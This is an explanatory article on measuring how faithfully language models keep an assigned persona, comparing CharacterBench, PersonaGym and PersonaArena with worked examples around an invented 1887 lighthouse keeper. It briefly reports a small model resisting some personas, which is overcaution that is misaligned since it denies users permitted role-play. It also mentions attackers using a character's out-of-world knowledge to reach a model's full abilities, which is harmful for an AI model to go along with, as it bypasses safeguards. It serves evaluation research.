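# Evaluating how well language models maintain a customised persona

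## What it means for a chatbot to keep an assigned character

A chatbot persona is an identity that a language model plays in conversation, such as a friend, a historical figure, a villain in a game, or a patient for medical students to interview. A user or developer writes a description of the character, called the profile, and the model answers as that character instead of as a general assistant. Researchers call this role-playing or character-based dialogue. Persona fidelity is how closely the model's replies match the profile and the conversation so far. To measure it, researchers send messages to the character and have people or other language models score the replies.

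### Setting up a persona

Hester Boyle is an invented character with a short profile:

> Hester Boyle, 58, keeps a lighthouse on the coast of Maine. The year is 1887. She is a widow with one son, Daniel, who fishes for cod. She distrusts steamships and will not set foot on one. She speaks in short, dry sentences.

A user has told Hester that his sister is getting married in Portland on Saturday, and Hester has told him that she fell on the tower stairs on Tuesday and can hardly walk. Now he writes, "The steamer for Portland leaves on Friday. Will you come to the wedding with me?" The model, as Hester, answers, "On a steamer? No. And not with this leg."

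Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CHARACTERBENCH*, a large set of standard tests for role-playing models, describe this arrangement with a formula. Without its turn numbers, it is:

*y* = LLM(*P*, *C* + *u*)

Here *P* is the profile, *C* is the conversation so far (the user's messages and the character's replies in order), *u* is the user's new message, and the plus sign means that *u* is added to the end of *C*. The language model takes all of this as input and produces the reply *y*. Evaluators score the reply by checking it against the profile and the conversation.

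The model starts afresh for each reply. Its only information about Hester herself is in *P* and *C*. The rest comes from its training, which covers lighthouses and tides but also radio, penicillin and computer programming. Each reply then becomes part of *C* for the next turn, so mistakes stay in the input. If the model once writes that Daniel is a lawyer, the input for every later reply will contain both that mistake and the profile's description of him as a cod fisherman.

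*CharacterGLM* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides a character's profile into attributes, which mostly affect what the character talks about (identity, interests, views, experiences, achievements, relationships), and behaviours, which affect tone and style (catchphrases, dialect, a gentle or cold manner). Hester's distrust of steamships is an attribute, and her short, dry sentences are a behaviour. A model can easily get the attribute right and the behaviour wrong, for example by expressing her distrust in a long, flowery paragraph.

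### Four meanings of "consistent"

People who call a character consistent may mean that its replies agree with its profile, with what it said earlier, with the world it lives in, or with how a person would behave. Five possible answers to the wedding invitation show how a reply can meet some of these standards and fail others.

| Hester's reply | Agrees with profile | Agrees with conversation | Fits her world | Sounds like a person |
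|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On a steamer? No. And not with this leg." | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Gladly. I do love a steamer. My leg can rest on deck." | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Not by steamer. I'll walk to the train. My legs are sound." | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "No steamers. Radio gives gales for Friday. Leg's bad, too." | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "I am Hester Boyle. I am 58. I distrust steamships. My leg is injured. I decline." | yes | yes | yes | no |

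*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes persona consistency errors, which contradict the speaker's profile, from consistency errors, which contradict the speaker's earlier lines. Beyond strict logical contradictions, it also counts pairs of lines that the same persona would be unlikely to say, such as looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events. This broader definition suits ordinary conversation, where strict contradictions are only part of the problem, but it makes every label depend on judgement. For example, someone who dislikes sporting events may still look forward to watching a grandchild play.

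Errors about the character's world are harder to find by comparing sentences. Hester's profile doesn't mention radio, so a checker has to know that broadcasting came decades after 1887. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of error "character hallucination". Its example is a person from ancient Rome who is asked how to write Python and starts coding, when the right response is bafflement. The name is a little confusing, because hallucination in a language model usually means a false statement, and here the statement may be true. CharacterBench uses the term "boundary consistency" for whether a character keeps to the knowledge that its time and world allow.

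In the last reply in the table, Hester contradicts none of the facts in her profile, but she recites them, which people don't normally do when a neighbour invites them to a wedding. People given a profile tend to make the same mistake. For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) paid pairs of strangers to chat in assigned roles. The players talked about their own characters too much, so the researchers had to add an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them.

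Studies separate these meanings differently. For CharacterGLM, raters marked a reply "out of character" if it departed from the profile, such as when an ancient character talked about modern things, and a "contradiction" if it conflicted with the conversation or the profile. Hester's radio would be out of character under these labels but would fall under boundary consistency in CharacterBench, so scores with similar names from two studies may count different mistakes. The choice of label also affects how far apart two models appear. CharacterGLM's raters found ChatGLM2, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot from 2023, out of character in 52.5% of its replies and GPT-4 in 3.5%, while their contradiction rates were 2.8% and 1.0% respectively.

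### Fidelity, general quality and safety

A fluent, accurate and helpful answer can still portray a character badly. If Hester cut her leg in the fall and the user asks how she will treat it, "a course of antibiotics" is sensible medicine, but antibiotics were not available in 1887. Conversely, Shao and colleagues point out that a model playing a mathematician may struggle with hard mathematical problems and still play the part well, provided it has a mathematician's opinions and tastes.

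Zhang and colleagues found that giving a model a profile made its character easier to recognise but did not make it more engaging. They had people chat with a model that received a profile and with a similar model that received none. Each person then saw two profiles and guessed which one belonged to their partner. They guessed right 81% of the time when the model had a profile and 59% when it had none, where chance would give 50%. On a five-point scale, they rated the model with a profile less engaging, at 3.50 against 3.88. Its consistency rating was 3.44 against 3.36, a gap too small to mean much with 100 conversations per model.

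Safety is separate from the ability to keep a character. In the CharacterGLM study, ten raters each created two characters, talked with every model for at least 20 turns, and gave marks from 1 to 5. Every model scored between 4.74 and 5.00 for safety, but consistency scores ranged from 2.73 to 4.33, so a developer would have learned almost nothing from the safety scores about which model could hold a character.

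With some characters, fidelity conflicts with safety. Shao and colleagues, who trained a model to play Lord Voldemort, warn that a vivid villain may say offensive things and a vivid Machiavelli may manipulate people. A score that adds fidelity to safety hides this conflict, and its weights determine whether it favours tame villains or cruel ones. But fidelity can also improve safety. Shao and colleagues note that attackers may exploit a character's knowledge of things outside its world to reach everything the underlying model can do. If so, a Hester who has never heard of computers is safer as well as more faithful.

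### Who writes personas, and what depends on them

Users write many of the characters in companion apps. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) cites May 2025 figures of more than 25 million monthly users and 18 million characters for Character.AI, the best-known such service. If a character forgets last night's conversation or changes its manner, a user who returns to it every evening no longer has the same companion.

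Convincing companion chatbots carry risks. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that young users treated Character.AI's chatbots as friends, therapists and romantic partners. Earlier in 2026, the company settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. It filed for bankruptcy protection in October and kept operating while it looked for a buyer, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. It has since agreed to sell to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, according to Dent (2026) in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the platform will continue and that existing users will keep their characters and chat histories,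 although accounts of under-18s will not pass to the buyer. As of 5 December 2026, the sale still needed court approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

Developers, teachers and researchers also write character profiles, and the harm a lapse does depends on the use. A game character who mentions the internet in a medieval village spoils the fiction. A historical figure who tutors schoolchildren teaches them something false if it expresses modern opinions. A simulated patient must keep the same symptoms throughout the interview and not volunteer the diagnosis, or the medical student learns the wrong lesson. Social scientists use personas as synthetic survey respondents, and software companies use them as stand-in customers. In both cases, people draw conclusions from the persona's choices, and nobody may ever read the dialogue.

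*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model acts in character as well as talks in character. A model can write eloquently as a vegan and then put meat in the shopping basket, and a test of conversation alone would miss this. The benchmark gives the model a profile with hundreds of details, sets it an everyday errand that never names the trait under test, and checks what it does. The same errand can take the form of a questionnaire, a chat, a website or a desktop program. The best of 20 model configurations, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7% of the tasks in full, so current models can often act on a trait without a reminder. But when the same scenario existed in all four forms, models passed all four only 37.9% to 64.3% of the time.

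### From Persona-Chat to the benchmarks

Chatbots had trouble keeping a consistent identity before the modern ones appeared. Welleck and colleagues quote a neural network from 2015 that said "i'm a lawyer" when asked about its job, then said it was a doctor when the question was reworded. It had learned from dialogue by many speakers and had no single identity to maintain.

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues introduced Persona-Chat, a dataset of conversations between people playing assigned characters. Paid workers wrote 1,155 personas, each at least five short sentences long. One described a vegetarian who liked swimming and whose father used to work for Ford. Other workers were paired up to play these characters and get to know each other, which produced 10,907 conversations. The researchers worried that models would succeed by matching words, so they had every profile reworded. For example,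 "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". For at least one model, most of the apparent use of the persona did come from shared vocabulary. When asked to pick the true next line from 20 candidates, it was right 34.9% of the time without a profile, 51.1% with the original profile and 35.1% with the reworded one.

Welleck and colleagues turned Persona-Chat into a test for contradictions using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Workers reduced each profile sentence to a simple fact, such as "I, have pet, dog". Sentences with the same fact counted as agreeing, and sentences with a swapped fact, such as "short" for "tall", counted as contradicting. The researchers trained a classifier on the resulting 310,110 pairs and used it to lower the score of any candidate reply that contradicted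 the profile. On a test about things the speaker owns or has, with contradictory replies planted among the options, the share of cases in which the chatbot ranked a contradiction first fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. In live chats with people, contradictions fell by less, from 25% of replies to 16%.

*MoCoRP* (2025) recounts how later work on persona consistency still draws on this approach. But the method assumes that every contradiction lies within a single pair of sentences. It could catch Hester's sudden love of steamers, but would probably miss the radio, because noticing that it clashes with the year requires knowing when radio arrived. It also cannot flag a Hester who recites her profile.

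Large language models let users create a character with a one-line instruction. Wang and colleagues describe the early results as convincing on the surface but unstable, with models falling out of character over many turns or when the scene changed. Researchers call the gradual loss of character "persona drift". In 2023, two projects tried to fix such weaknesses by training models further.

For Character-LLM, Shao and colleagues trained a separate small model for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Voldemort. They used GPT-3.5 to turn Wikipedia articles into more than a thousand scenes from each character's life. They also included fewer than 100 "protective" scenes per character, in which someone presses the character about things it could not know. When asked for a sorting program in Python, the Beethoven model answered the request if it had been trained without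 the protective scenes, but responded as if it did not understand if it had been trained with them. The models matched the much larger ChatGPT overall but had trouble reflecting their characters' values. The scores warrant some caution because OpenAI's models wrote the scenes, helped write the interview questions and marked the answers.

CharacterGLM instead uses one model that accepts any profile. Its developers trained it on Chinese conversations from paid role-players, novels and scripts, GPT-4, and early users who corrected replies they disliked. The largest version performed about as well as GPT-4. It scored 4.21 overall in the developers' own ratings, against 4.15 for GPT-4, but GPT-4 led by one percentage point in direct comparisons.

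A model that accepts any profile needs to be tested with many kinds of character, and early benchmarks had few. One benchmark reviewed in the CharacterBench paper scored 13 dimensions but covered only 77 characters, all fictional. CharacterBench, from December 2024, has 22,859 human-scored samples and 3,956 characters, and scores memory, knowledge, persona, emotion, morality and believability. It also includes questions written for each dimension, because ordinary conversation may never touch the quality under test, as when Hester talks about the weather for an hour and steamships never come up.

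## Choosing what to score

A rubric lists the qualities that evaluators score and describes the kind of reply that earns each score. Zhou and colleagues chose six broad aspects for the CharacterBench rubric, from memory to believability, after reviewing earlier benchmarks and drawing on social psychology. They then read 80 conversations between people and character-playing models and refined the aspects into eleven dimensions, each scored separately. They cite a work of psychology for five of the six aspects, but these works describe human abilities that sometimes correspond only loosely to what the raters scored.

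### Memory and knowledge

The definition of memory as the ability to take in, store, keep and retrieve information comes from Alan Baddeley's textbook *Human Memory* (1997). The single dimension under it, memory consistency, is narrower and measures only whether a reply agrees with the facts and events of the conversation so far. If the user asks Hester where she fell, "Tower stairs" passes and "On the rocks" fails. Because the model receives the whole conversation as input for every reply, the score measures whether it finds and uses the right line, and is little evidence of storage in Baddeley's sense.

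Zhou and colleagues cite John Anderson's *Cognitive Psychology and Its Implications* (2005) for the knowledge aspect, which they divide into what a character should know and what it should not.

Fact accuracy measures whether the model gets the facts of its character's life right. It can't be scored for Hester, because she is invented and no facts about her exist outside her profile. The dimension covers 105 characters, all well-known figures. The model sees a brief profile of each, and the researchers keep back a fuller biography. One figure is Deng Shichang, a Chinese naval officer who commanded the warship Zhiyuan and died in battle in 1894. When asked which ship he commanded, one model named the Dingyuan and got the lowest grade. A low score here may only mean that the model learned little Chinese naval history in training, not that it ignored the profile.

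Boundary consistency concerns knowledge from outside the character's time and world. Suppose the user asks Hester whether she heard the gale warning on the radio. "On the what? Glass is falling. That's warning enough" passes, but "We have no radio in 1887" fails even though it is true, because a woman of 1887 would not know what a radio is. The CharacterBench raters were just as strict, giving the lowest grade to an official in ancient China who said that his era had no such devices as computers, because he should not know that a computer is a device.

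### Persona and emotion

CharacterBench calls one aspect "persona", using the word more narrowly than to mean a character's whole identity. It takes the term from Carl Jung's *Two Essays on Analytical Psychology*, where the persona is the face people present to meet society's expectations of their role. The aspect has two dimensions, which follow CharacterGLM's division between attributes and behaviours.

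Attribute consistency measures whether a reply fits the facts and views in the profile. When the user asks what Hester's son does, "Fishes for cod" passes and "He's a lawyer in Portland" fails. Behaviour consistency measures whether the reply fits the character's manner. When the user asks about last night's storm, "Loud. Lamp stayed lit" passes. "Oh, it was magnificent! The waves rose like mountains and I wept at the sight" fails, even though it contradicts no fact or view in the profile.

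The aspect of emotion goes back to a 1990 paper by Peter Salovey and John Mayer on emotional intelligence. Emotional self-regulation is meant to measure how well a character identifies and manages its own feelings. Suppose Hester has said that she lay at the foot of the stairs cursing them. If the user asks how she felt at that moment, "Angry. Thirty years I've climbed those stairs" passes and "Peaceful. I enjoyed the rest" fails. The grades are based on whether the character names the right feeling and whether the reply fits the profile. Despite the metric's name, they don't assess how the character manages the feeling.

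Empathetic responsiveness measures how well the character recognises and soothes the user's feelings. Suppose the user says he is counting the days to his sister's wedding, then asks Hester how she thinks he feels. The reply "Happy. You've grinned all week, and it does me good to see it" would pass, while "Frightened, I expect" would fail.

### Morality and believability

For morality, CharacterBench cites Lawrence Kohlberg's *The Philosophy of Moral Development* (1981). Kohlberg studied how people reason about right and wrong, but the paper's raters only checked each reply for unsafe content, such as abuse, bias or approval of a crime.

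Morality stability measures whether replies stay acceptable when the user sends toxic messages. If the user says he plans to rob the steamer's purser and asks Hester to hide him, "I'll not. Go home" passes and "Back room. Serves them right" fails. Morality robustness measures the same thing when the profile itself is immoral. Suppose Hester's profile also says she lures ships onto the rocks and sells their cargo. When the user asks whether she will light the lamp tonight, "It's lit. There are men aboard" passes, and "No. Let her strike" fails even though it fits the profile.

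Believability is the only aspect not based on a psychologist's work. It comes from the CharacterGLM study, where Zhou and colleagues defined human-likeness as how closely replies resemble natural human communication, and engagement as the ability to catch attention or arouse curiosity. CharacterBench keeps both and adds emotional connection to the definition of engagement.

Suppose the user asks Hester about the weather. For human-likeness, "(squints at the water) Fog by noon. Mind the path" passes, and "Weather depends on wind, temperature and humidity" fails. For engagement, "Fog by noon. Last one this thick, a cow walked into my kitchen" passes, and "The weather is fine. Every day is a gift" fails.

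### What the grades mean

Zhou and colleagues read 200 samples for each dimension before they set its scale. The two moral dimensions have a 2-point scale, safe or unsafe. Human-likeness and engagement have a 5-point scale, and boundary consistency has a 3-point scale. The researchers test behaviour consistency in two ways. When they replace the character's manner with a new one and continue with an ordinary message, they use a 3-point scale. When a language model writes a question about a trait already in the profile, they use a 4-point scale, as they do for all the other dimensions.

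The 4-point scale for memory shows how the grades work. Suppose the user asks Hester when she fell, and where.

| Grade | Meaning | Hester's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Agrees with the conversation and covers the whole answer | "Tuesday, on the tower stairs." |
| 3 | Right but incomplete | "Tuesday." |
| 2 | Avoids the question | "Never you mind." |
| 1 | Contradicts the conversation | "Sunday, on the rocks." |

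Grade 2 goes to a reply that "does not directly answer the user's utterance", so an evasive reply scores above a wrong one, and a model that dodges every question never gets the lowest grade. This grade is also a little unfair to a character like Hester, since "Never you mind" may be what she would say.

Written grade descriptions still need interpretation. Grade 3 for memory includes replies that use "different wording" from the conversation. Yet in one scored example, a general says he means to go to school after the war, then later says he wants to become a learned person, and the raters gave that reply a 4. They seem to have interpreted the grade sensibly, but a judge model that applied the description literally could have given the reply a 3.

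The top grade for human-likeness, "Definitely a real character's response", requires both the words and the non-verbal cues (actions and expressions, such as Hester's squint) to fit the profile. The top grade in the 4-point form of behaviour consistency likewise requires both gestures and rhetorical references. A Hester who only speaks can't earn full marks on either scale. This suits written role-play, where stage directions are common, but a developer of a telephone character would have to rewrite both grades.

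### Sparse and dense dimensions

Raters can score a dense dimension, such as human-likeness, in every reply, but a sparse one, such as memory consistency, only in some. If Hester says "Fog by noon", a rater can judge whether the reply sounds human but not whether her memory is consistent. CharacterBench classes its four morality and believability dimensions as dense and the other seven as sparse.

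To score a sparse dimension, an evaluator has to prepare a test question with a target, but a dense dimension needs no target. The target is the part of the profile or conversation that the question is about, and the rater checks the reply against it. For the question about Hester's fall, the target is her earlier line about the tower stairs.

Some replies are uninformative even on a dense dimension. "Fog by noon" passes as morally acceptable, but so would almost any reply about fog. This is why CharacterBench sends toxic messages to test the moral dimensions, even though it classes those dimensions as dense.

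Behaviour consistency is hard to classify. CharacterBench calls it sparse, but Hester's short, dry sentences ought to show whenever she speaks. A quirk such as swearing only at steamships would be sparse. Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence on this, having tested the benchmark's judge model with and without the target. On the Chinese data, the correlation between its memory scores and the human ones was 0.80 with the target and 0.32 without. For behaviour consistency with ordinary messages, the figures were 0.65 and 0.59. That gap is too small to show much, since the correlation for morality stability, which has no target to remove, also differed between the two versions, at 0.66 and 0.58. So the judge needed to be given the earlier line that a memory question was about, but could mostly recognise a manner of speech without help.

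### Three other rubrics

Other teams use different categories. CharacterEval, a 2024 Chinese benchmark by Tu and colleagues, has 13 metrics in four groups: conversational ability, character consistency, role-playing attractiveness and a personality test.

*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) derives five tasks from decision theory, the study of how people do and should make choices, and scores each task on a scale from 1 to 5.

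- **Expected action:** the character faces a situation and decides what to do. Hester might see a steamer run aground below the lighthouse.
- **Action justification:** the character explains something that it has supposedly done.
- **Linguistic habits:** the reply has the right vocabulary, tone and style.
- **Persona consistency:** the character answers direct questions about its profile.
- **Toxicity control:** the character responds to provocative questions on sensitive topics.

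The justification task is safer as a measure of whether a model's explanation sounds like the character. A model can write a persuasive reason that played no part in its choice, so Samuel and colleagues' claim that the justifications reveal its internal reasoning is doubtful.

*PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) puts the character into a simulated social scene with two or three others and scores the whole scene instead of one reply. Seven of its eight metrics come from an earlier benchmark, CharacterBox: knowledge accuracy, behavioural accuracy, emotional expression, personality traits, immersion, behavioural coherence and adaptability. The eighth, interaction richness, is new and measures the breadth and depth of the character's social responses.

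The table compares the three with CharacterBench.

| Rubric | Adds | Merges | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterEval | Fluency; a personality test | Puts empathy and human-likeness in one group, attractiveness | Morality |
| PersonaGym | Choosing an action; justifying an action | Has one toxicity score in place of two moral ones | Memory of the conversation; emotion; engagement |
| PersonaArena | Personality traits; immersion; adaptability; interaction richness | Has one score for emotional expression in place of two for emotion | Morality; a separate score for memory |

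All four rubrics check, in some form, what the character knows or is and how it behaves. They differ most on morality, which two of them leave out. Shi and colleagues say they study role-playing ability itself and leave open whether models should play harmful characters convincingly. PersonaGym does not score memory because each of its questions stands alone. A model that forgets what its character said earlier therefore loses no points.

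Whether raters score single replies or whole scenes matters as much as what is on the list. A rater can tell from one reply whether Hester got her son's trade right, but needs to see the whole scene to judge whether she adapted when the others changed the subject. However, a score for a whole scene doesn't show which line went wrong, and a developer needs to know that to fix the character.

### Do the dimensions measure different things?

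Eleven scores are more informative than one only if they can diverge. As defined, several of CharacterBench's dimensions overlap. The lowest grade for boundary consistency covers replies that break the limits of a character's behaviour or preferences as well as its knowledge, so if Hester says "I do love a steamer", the reply could fail on both boundary consistency and attribute consistency. The top grades for emotional self-regulation, human-likeness and engagement all require the reply to fit the profile, so if Hester gushes, the reply can lose marks on all three as well as on behaviour consistency. An average over the eleven dimensions therefore counts fit with the profile several times, giving it a weight that nobody chose.

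The results from PersonaArena suggest that its metrics overlap. Shi and colleagues tested 18 models, and the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, came last on seven of the eight metrics. However, the order of two models can still change from one metric to another. Qwen3-14B beat GPT-oss by 0.29 points on knowledge accuracy but trailed it by 0.31 on interaction richness.

The scores mostly rise together, perhaps because better models are better at everything, or because a judge's overall impression affects every score it gives. The second is a real risk in PersonaArena, where each judge model gives all eight scores for the same scene. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

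PersonaGym reports that Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024 that resisted taking on some personas, scored 4.94 out of 5 for toxicity control but 2.47 for action justification. A model that declines to play a persona says nothing toxic, so it can score almost perfectly on toxicity control while failing to maintain the persona. Averaging the five task scores would have made the model look like a mediocre role-player and hidden its reluctance to take on the role.

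CharacterBench scores each sample on only one dimension, so one impression of a reply can't influence several scores. However, evaluators can't use those samples to check whether replies that do well on one dimension also do well on another. An evaluator with a new rubric can check this by having people score a small batch of replies on every dimension. If the scores on two dimensions nearly always agree, one of the dimensions is probably redundant.

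### Warmth and the cold character

Some dimensions reward a character for being nice, regardless of its profile. The clearest case is empathetic responsiveness, whose four grades are defined without reference to the profile. The top grade goes to a reply that "not only accurately identifies the user's emotions but also perfectly responds to them".

Suppose Hester's profile also called her cold. Her best answer to the question about the user's feelings might be "Happy, I suppose." This fits the description of grade 3, because it identifies the feeling but offers no warmth. A warmer reply would earn a 4 but be less like her. The emotional self-regulation scale has less of this problem, because its top grade goes to a reply that "perfectly aligns with the character profile".

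Zhou and colleagues gave the general-purpose models a standard prompt for playing any character. It tells them to follow the profile, but also to be engaging and to make the conversation a source of "comfort and fun". These instructions can conflict when the character is, for example, a bitter recluse.

The dimension has some merit. Cold people still notice what others feel, so a character that mistakes joy for fear has failed at something basic, and the lowest grade captures that failure. In the paper's example of this grade, a ruthless assassin tells a determined, optimistic woman that she must have felt scared and helpless. He gets the lowest score because he misread her, even though his reply is warm. A character who is only cold misses just the highest of the four grades. But this penalty always falls on cold replies, so across many cold profiles the benchmark will favour models that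 are warm with everyone.

Engagement and PersonaArena's interaction richness raise a similar worry, because both may penalise a model for playing some characters accurately. A reply must be witty or introduce something new to get the top grade for engagement, so an accurate portrayal of a boring character would miss it. Interaction richness scores the breadth and depth of social responses, which is likely to favour talkative characters over a lighthouse keeper who speaks in short, dry sentences.

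Splitting the dimension fixes this. A fidelity rubric should score whether the model recognises the user's feeling, at least for any character that could be expected to notice it. It should also score the response to that feeling, if the top grade describes the response that this character would give. Warmth for its own sake is a quality of the product, which the developer of a companion app may well want to measure but should report separately.

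### Why CharacterBench has no personality test

A personality inventory is a standard questionnaire that measures a person's traits or assigns them a type. The Big Five scores people on five traits, including extraversion, and the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator sorts them into 16 types. It seems natural to give one to a character and check whether the result matches the persona.

Zhou and colleagues decided against it for two reasons. A fair test would need a very full profile of every character, and it would need standardised conditions that have been shown to be reliable, which open conversation does not provide. Hester's profile illustrates the first reason, since it is five sentences long and doesn't say whether she is curious about art or keeps a tidy house. If the model answers yes to both, raters have no basis for marking it wrong.

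The argument is weaker for famous characters, whose books or biographies give a fuller picture. CharacterEval, whose characters all come from novels and scripts, includes a personality test. However, *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) tests its models on both CharacterBench and CharacterEval but reports only the other three groups of CharacterEval's metrics.

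If personality isn't scored, inconsistent traits can go unnoticed. A trait is a pattern over many situations, so a rater who sees one reply at a time can't see it. Hester might seem timid in five replies and fearless in five others, even though all ten fit her profile. PersonaArena has judges score personality traits from a whole scene, without a questionnaire. Its profiles include personality traits and values as well as facts, so the judges have something to check against.

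### Picking dimensions for a given use

An evaluator can start with the lapse that would do the most harm. For a historical figure who tutors schoolchildren, such as Cleopatra, that is a false statement about the past, so fact accuracy and boundary consistency come first. Engagement comes later because a dull tutor does less harm than an inaccurate one.

A simulated patient needs memory and attribute consistency to keep its symptoms steady. If the profile says the patient doesn't know the diagnosis, boundary consistency checks that the patient doesn't reveal it. Empathetic responsiveness should be left out, since a patient isn't there to comfort the medical student. For a companion, memory and behaviour consistency matter most, and the moral dimensions should be reported separately. For personas that stand in for customers or survey respondents, choices matter more than conversation, so they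 call for attribute consistency and a test like PersonaGym's expected-action task.

The evaluator then tests each dimension by writing the best reply the character could give and marking it with the rubric. If that reply can't earn full marks, the grade or the question needs to change. Hester's "Never you mind", for example, would earn 2 points out of 4 for memory. The evaluator could ask about something she would be willing to discuss, or give full marks for a refusal that fits the profile. Changing the question is usually better, because a refusal doesn't show that the model remembers the answer. If no possible reply could fail a dimension, as with fact accuracy for an invented character, the evaluator should drop that dimension.

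The best way to combine scores also depends on how the persona will be used. An average suits a companion, because an occasional flat reply is tolerable. With a simulated patient, one changed symptom can spoil a whole interview, so the share of interviews with no contradictions is more useful than an average.

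## Getting the character to show what is being scored

A character's replies to ordinary messages often give no evidence about a sparse dimension. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user tells a character, "You must have sacrificed a lot," and the character replies, "Sacrifice? It's all worth it," which shows nothing about its memory or its knowledge of its own century. Researchers have tried to bring out such qualities with written questions, staged scenes and simulated users, and the choice of method affects what a score means.

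### Collecting the conversations

CharacterBench puts each test question at the end of an existing conversation, so Zhou and colleagues first collected 13,162 dialogues in Chinese, featuring 3,956 characters, from four sources.

| Source | Characters | Dialogues | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of paid workers, one as the character and one as the user | 2,485 | 3,269 | 16.3 |
| Workers talking to characters played by seven language models | 1,017 | 4,827 | 14.9 |
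| Novels and scripts, by way of CharacterEval | 77 | 4,563 | 3.2 |
| Two language models talking to each other | 500 | 503 | 19.0 |

The character counts add up to slightly more than 3,956, presumably because some characters appear in more than one source.

The workers who played characters also marked every exchange that touched on the character's attributes or the limits of its knowledge, which later helped the researchers write test questions. Conversations between two models needed more intervention because they were otherwise monotonous, often departed from the profiles and tended to stop within ten turns. The researchers kept only the last five turns, summarised the rest as background and prompted the models to continue, until the conversation came to a natural end.

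### Writing a question around a target

For a sparse dimension, the researchers pick a target from the profile or the conversation and build a question around it. If *T* is the target and the other letters mean what they did before, the procedure is:

*T* = extract(*P*) or extract(*C*)

*u* = filter(write(*P*, *C*, *T*))

*y* = LLM(*P*, *C* + *u*)

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a character from 17th-century England. The target is the part of the profile that gives this time and place, and the question is whether the character is familiar with computers. A reply that begins "Of course, computers" fails boundary consistency.

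A boundary can also come from a character's education. In another example, the character is a present-day student who has taken hardly any history courses. A user asks him whether the Tang dynasty's imperial academy taught in the same way as modern schools. He says he isn't sure because history wasn't his subject, and this response gets the top grade.

People wrote the boundary questions, and GPT-4 and GLM-4 wrote the questions on memory, facts and emotion. The attribute consistency questions include some written by people and some by the models. The instructions to the models are mostly about not giving the answer away, as these questions for Hester show.

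| Dimension | Target | Usable question | Poor question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory consistency | She fell on the tower stairs | "Where was it you fell?" | "Was it the tower stairs you fell on?" |
| Attribute consistency | Daniel fishes for cod | "What does your boy do for a living?" | "Does your boy still fish for cod?" |
| Emotional self-regulation | She lay cursing the stairs | "How did you feel, lying at the foot of the stairs?" | "Were you angry, lying there?" |
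| Behaviour consistency | Short, dry sentences | "What was last night's storm like?" | "Do you always talk so little?" |

A model could answer any of the poor questions correctly by saying yes. If the question is about behaviour, a yes would also describe Hester's manner without showing it.

A language model then checks each draft. For memory questions, it looks for the answer in the lines chosen as the target. If the answer is elsewhere in the conversation, the model selects the right lines, and if the answer is nowhere, it rejects the question. People also check that the question sounds like the user and follows from the conversation. For behaviour questions, a model classifies the question as concerning either an attribute or a behaviour. This check may be less helpful, because a question about last night's storm doesn't obviously concern either, yet it is the kind of indirect question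 the researchers wanted.

Answers can also leak through the profile. The fact accuracy test is supposed to withhold most of a historical figure's biography. But in a published example about the warlord Cao Cao, the English version of the brief profile lists the achievements that the question asks about, while the Chinese original leaves them out. A model tested in English could copy the answer from it. One example can't show how common such leaks are, but it is a good reason to check translated tests for them as well as for accuracy.

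### Messages without a target

Dense dimensions need no target, so for human-likeness and engagement, Zhou and colleagues reused whatever the user said next in the original dialogue. For the moral dimensions, they wrote 900 toxic messages by hand, 100 in each of nine categories such as insults and crime. A character receives one to three of these in a row, and raters score only its reply to the last.

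The form of behaviour consistency that gives the character a new manner, one of 130 the researchers wrote, also uses the next ordinary message. If Hester's new profile made her gushing and sentimental, a gushing reply would pass. However, the conversation would still contain her old lines, all short and dry, and the model would have to follow the new profile instead of imitating them.

### How often the questions expose a failure

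To find out whether the questions work, Zhou and colleagues counted how many replies from the seven models got the lowest grade.

| Dimension | Lowest-grade replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour consistency (new manner, ordinary message) | 1,015 of 2,198 | 46.2% |
| Fact accuracy | 738 of 1,776 | 41.6% |
| Boundary consistency | 581 of 1,472 | 39.5% |
| Memory consistency | 402 of 1,714 | 23.5% |
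| Morality robustness | 352 of 2,288 | 15.4% |
| Morality stability | 335 of 2,290 | 14.6% |
| Attribute consistency (human-written question) | 168 of 1,243 | 13.5% |
| Attribute consistency (model-written question) | 215 of 1,651 | 13.0% |
| Empathetic responsiveness | 171 of 1,335 | 12.8% |
| Human-likeness | 215 of 1,742 | 12.3% |
| Engagement | 190 of 1,714 | 11.1% |
| Emotional self-regulation | 123 of 1,274 | 9.7% |
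| Behaviour consistency (model-written question) | 206 of 2,162 | 9.5% |

They report that the share exceeds 10% on every dimension, but by their own counts the last two rows fall just short. A bigger problem is that the share depends on the models as well as the questions. A perfect character would never get the lowest grade, however good the question. A better test of the questions would count all replies that bear on the target, whether right or wrong, and compare that with the figure for ordinary messages.

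The two forms of behaviour consistency are hard to compare because their lowest grades have different criteria. A reply to a model-written question gets the lowest grade only if it conflicts with the character's manner, but when the character has a new manner and the message is ordinary, a reply gets it for showing almost none of that manner. The old lines still in the conversation may also have raised the 46.2% figure.

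A single model can also considerably raise the share of replies that get the lowest grade. Claude 3 Opus wrote 117 of the 215 lowest-grade replies for human-likeness and 92 of the 190 for engagement. Without it, both shares would be about 7%.

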